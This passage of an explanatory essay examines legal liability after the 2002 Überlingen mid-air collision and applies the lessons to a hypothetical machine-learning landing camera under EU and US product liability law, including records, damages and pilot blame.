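After the 2002 Überlingen crash, the question of licences hardly arose for the pilots or the controller, because the pilots were dead and a man who had lost family in the crash killed the controller in February 2004. However, the regulator decided in 2005 to start licensing the technicians who maintain air traffic control equipment, according to *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*.

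Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter and negligent disruption of public transport. The court convicted three managers, who received suspended one-year sentences, and the leader of the maintenance project. It acquitted the other four, including the controller who was on a break. Press reports disagree about the project leader's penalty. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) gives a fine of 13,500 francs and 90 days in jail, while The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* gives a fine of 150 francs. Swiss courts can set a fine as a number of days multiplied by a daily rate, so both reports are probably garbled versions of the same penalty, 90 days at 150 francs a day, which comes to 13,500 francs.

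The defendants largely blamed the controller on duty. The judge replied that "a simple ban on coffee breaks would have been enough" (Reuters, 2007) and that nobody could excuse themselves by arguing that someone else might have prevented the disaster. In *The Überlingen Case*, Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012) summarise the ruling as finding a failure to fix known safety deficiencies. Prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, partly because he was unaware of how the centre was working. This is uncomfortable because it can reward executives for not asking how their operations are run.

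Courts do not always convict managers either. According to Swissinfo's *Managers acquitted in Crossair trial*, a Swiss federal court acquitted six former managers of the airline Crossair over a crash near Zurich that killed 24 people, and rejected as unfounded the claim that they had encouraged pilots to break safety rules.

**Germany.** Zurich controlled the airspace over part of southern Germany. The court in Konstanz held the German state liable because it had never validly transferred the task of securing that airspace to Switzerland (DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) quotes the ruling). The airline wanted €2.6 million for its aircraft and protection from the families' claims, but the court did not set an amount (AviationPros, *Germany to Pay Damages to Russian Airline for 2002 Collision*). An appeal was still pending in September 2008, when Expatica (2008)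 reported the ruling against Skyguide's insurer. The insurer had argued that the Tupolev should have avoided the other aircraft. The court gave the crew's manoeuvre no legal weight, although BFU had listed it as an immediate cause.

### The case against the equipment makers

Relatives of 30 victims sued two American companies, Honeywell and Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS). They first sued in the United States, but the makers persuaded the judge that another country's courts were more suitable. The case moved to Barcelona, the Tupolev's destination. Under a 1973 treaty on product liability, the Spanish courts applied the law of each company's home state, New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona for ACSS.

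The families alleged three defects:

- The pilot's manual did not say clearly that an advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction.
- The equipment failed to reverse its advisories when the conditions for a reversal were met.
- The makers should have used better reversal software, which had been proposed in 2000.

*La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2015) explains that the first court accepted only the complaint about the manual. The appeal court accepted all three complaints, and the Supreme Court upheld those about the manual and the missing reversal. The finding on the reversal is odd, because the usual explanation is that the two aircraft were too close in height for the software to issue one. A supreme court generally takes the facts as the lower courts found them, so its ruling may not settle what the equipment did.

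The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015) holds that when an airbag, a seat belt or a fire protection system fails to prevent the harm it exists to prevent, that failure is itself a dangerous defect. It rejects the makers' argument that their product had created no danger and was at worst useless. The same reasoning would cover a terrain warning system that fails to give a warning.

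The makers did win on the software design. The FAA's technical standard fixed the reversal logic, and they could not sell a version with improved logic until the agency approved one in April 2009, almost seven years after the collision. This defence did not cover the manual or the system's failure to work as specified. *Risk Regulation Through Liability Allocation*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, calls the judgment a landmark on defects and defences.

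The first court awarded about $10.5 million in total for the 30 deaths, whereas the appeal court awarded $3 million for a typical victim, half from each maker. The Supreme Court considered the Zurich control centre as much to blame as the equipment, but it could reduce only one maker's damages. Arizona law divides liability among everyone at fault, including those who were not sued, so ACSS's share fell from $1.5 million to $750,000. New Jersey law, as the experts proved it in court, divides liability only among the parties to the case, so Honeywell still owed $1.5 million for the same defects to each family that had not settled with it.

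### What Europe's new product liability law changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier. A landing camera placed on the market by that date stays under the old rules.

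The directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury or damage to property that is not used purely for business, so an airline could not use the directive to recover the price of a wrecked aircraft.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use and, if it is meant to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, and a warning in the manual cannot make an unsafe product safe. A maker who wrote "the pilot must cross-check the display at all times" would therefore still have to respond to evidence that people rarely do so.

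The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A family has little chance of doing so for a network with 2.25 million parameters, so the directive provides two kinds of help:

- **Disclosure.** Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The court can keep trade secrets confidential.
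- **Presumptions.** The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, it is enough to show that a defect is likely. The European Union's explanatory text names machine learning as an example and says that claimants need not explain how the AI system works.

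The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that complying with the law caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove the second defence. Honeywell and ACSS succeeded in Spain with an argument similar to the legal compliance defence. That argument would be much weaker for a landing camera, because EASA does not specify which images a company should use or what the network should output for them.

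Another person's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, but the victim's own fault can. A passenger's family could therefore recover full compensation from the manufacturer, while the family of a private pilot who was partly at fault might get less. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product was placed on the market, and most aircraft stay in service much longer than that.

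### What American approval protects

State law governs most product liability claims in the United States. The usual grounds are a manufacturing defect, where the item differs from its intended design; a design defect, where a safer design was feasible; and inadequate warnings or instructions.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims against manufacturers of aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats once the aircraft is 18 years old, unless it was flying a scheduled passenger service. A newly added part has its own 18-year period, starting when it is installed. Protection for the 1984 King Air that landed itself in Colorado began around 2002, but claims over its Autoland equipment, fitted in February 2025, could continue until 2043. The limit does not protect a manufacturer that concealed required safety information from the FAA, or bar claims by people who were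 not on board.

Federal approval is useful evidence for a manufacturer but does not generally give it immunity. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive*, a case about a light aircraft's engine, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that FAA certification does not displace state law on defective design. Two years later it found that the engine's maker could have asked the FAA to approve a change. A manufacturer is better protected when federal rules allow no other design, as with the collision avoidance software. Victims can rarely sue the FAA for approving a product, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that its certification decisions fall under an exception for policy judgements.

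### What the airline owes its passengers

Passengers rarely need to claim against the manufacturer first. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which covers most international flights, an airline is liable if an accident on board kills or injures a passenger. Up to 151,880 special drawing rights per passenger, a little over US$200,000, the airline is liable even if it proves that it was careful. Above that amount, it avoids liability only if it proves that neither it nor its staff was negligent, or that a third party was solely to blame. Its liability can also be reduced if the passenger was partly at fault. The European Union applies the same rules to its airlines' domestic flights.

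The airline can then try to recover the money from whoever made the faulty equipment. This arrangement suits victims, who get paid without having to work out whether the display or the pilot was wrong. It also explains why a court ordered the Tupolev's operator to compensate families although the Spanish courts found its crew blameless. The Supreme Court considered the compensation order irrelevant to the question of fault, since an airline's liability is strict within limits.

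### The same crash with a wrong display and a right one

Suppose a charter flight with paying passengers crosses a European border and approaches a small airfield in haze that is within the permitted limits. The camera display shows the runway 400 metres too close, which makes the aircraft appear too high. The pilot descends to correct this and hits the ground short of the runway, killing a passenger. Now suppose instead that the display correctly shows the aircraft as too low, but the pilot trusts the view outside and lands short in the same place.

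| Question | Wrong display, pilot follows it | Right display, pilot ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| What investigators would probably find | An undetected error, and a safety assessment that relied on the pilot to notice it | A low approach, and whatever made the pilot distrust the display |
| Licence | The pilot probably keeps it if the flight stayed within the display's limits | Retraining or suspension is more likely |
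| Prosecution | More likely for managers who knew of similar errors and did nothing | More likely for the pilot, if the disregard was serious |
| Airline's liability to the passenger's family | Up to the threshold in any case; above it unless the airline proves that it was not negligent | Almost certainly the full loss |
| Manufacturer under the EU directive | Probably liable | Not liable, unless a defect contributed |
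| Manufacturer in the United States | Liable if a safer design or better instructions would have prevented the crash | Not liable, unless a defect contributed |

The two product liability systems would treat the wrong display differently. An American court would probably find no manufacturing defect, because the network in the aircraft is the same one the company tested and froze. The family would have to show that a safer design was feasible, such as a cross-check against satellite positioning. The manufacturer could reply that every trained model makes some errors and that this one met its approved error rate. A European court would ask what safety the public is entitled to expect, and people generally expect a landing aid not to guide an aircraft into the ground. The manufacturer could still cite the approved error rate, but the argument would be weaker there.

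A manufacturer can still be at fault when its system displayed the right information, for example if the system had given so many false indications before that the pilot had learned to ignore it. Suppose a court finds the manufacturer 20% at fault and the pilot 80%, and the family's loss is $3 million. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer can owe the full $3 million and try to recover part of it from the airline. Under Arizona's rule, it owes $600,000. Under New Jersey's rule, as the Spanish courts understood it, the manufacturer owes the full amount if the family sues nobody else, and $600,000 if the airline is also a defendant.

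### Why the records decide

These two crashes have the same flight path, impact point and weather, and the pilot may be dead, so only a record of what the display showed can distinguish them.

Because a trained model is frozen, engineers can run the recorded images through the same software version and check whether it produces the same output. They need the images, the network's outputs and error margins, the runway the pilot selected, the database version, any action by the runtime monitor and what appeared on the screen. They also need the whole sequence of images, because the filter carries information from one image to the next.

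The camera images would take little storage. At one byte per pixel, a 90-second approach recorded in full by Daedalean's camera takes about 6.6 gigabytes before compression, and the 512 × 512 crops that the second network receives take about 140 megabytes. The crops may leave out a parallel runway that the system should have chosen, so it would be sensible to keep some full pictures too. The harder problem is that many light aircraft carry no crash-protected recorder.

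EASA's 2024 guidance separates explaining a system's behaviour after a flight from explaining it to the crew. Under the guidance, applicants should provide a way to record and retrieve the operating data needed for the post-flight explanation, including the pilot's interactions with the system. The guidance is not binding, so an aircraft without such a recorder would not automatically count as defective. If a binding rule required recording, however, the new directive would let a court presume a defect when the equipment was missing. EASA also disclaims liability for the accuracy and completeness of its guidance, so a manufacturer that followed it would be unlikely to recover from EASA any damages it had to pay.

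Good records can hurt a manufacturer as well as help it. If they show that the display drifted on 40 earlier approaches, the company will struggle to argue that nobody could have known. Recordings can also be used to prosecute crews, who may switch equipment off or say less if they fear this. ICAO's rules therefore restrict the use of cockpit voice and image recordings outside safety investigations, but courts can override that protection if they decide the case justifies it.

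### Do pilots take the blame for systems they cannot inspect?

Pilots' representatives have good reason to worry about this. The pilot in command is responsible for the flight but cannot examine the network, its training data or its error rates. After an accident, a lawyer can ask a pilot who followed a wrong display why they did not look outside, or ask one who ignored a correct display why they disregarded approved equipment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The Skyguide managers' defence shows how readily organisations blame the person closest to the accident.

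The courts did not accept this after Überlingen. The Swiss judge convicted managers who were not at work that night. The Spanish courts cleared the crew, reasoning that the controller had sounded as if he knew the whole traffic situation, that he had reported traffic where none was shown, and that the manual was unclear.

This is only partly reassuring. The Tupolev's pilots had died, so no prosecutor or licensing authority had to decide what to do with them, and the last judgment came more than 12 years after the collision. A surviving pilot could lose their licence or income within weeks. The crew also benefited from the confusing rules of 2002. Pilots today have a clear duty to follow a resolution advisory, so a court would probably be less forgiving of a crew that did not follow one. No comparable rule exists for a camera display, which makes it easier for a court to judge pilots in hindsight.

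Pilots rarely pay the compensation after an accident. The airline and the manufacturer do, and strict liability gives the airline a reason to buy better systems and the manufacturer a reason to build them. But this does not protect pilots from losing their licences, being prosecuted or having their reputations damaged, because those depend on their own conduct.

Pilots should answer for the things they control. They choose whether to use the display, whether to stay within its stated conditions and whether to go around when it disagrees with the view outside. A pilot who uses a clear-day system in fog should not be able to blame the network. But a pilot who stayed within the limits and had no independent way to check the guidance should not be punished for accepting it. Telling these cases apart takes evidence of what the pilot could see and what the display showed, so pilots have as much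 interest in good recordings as the victims do.
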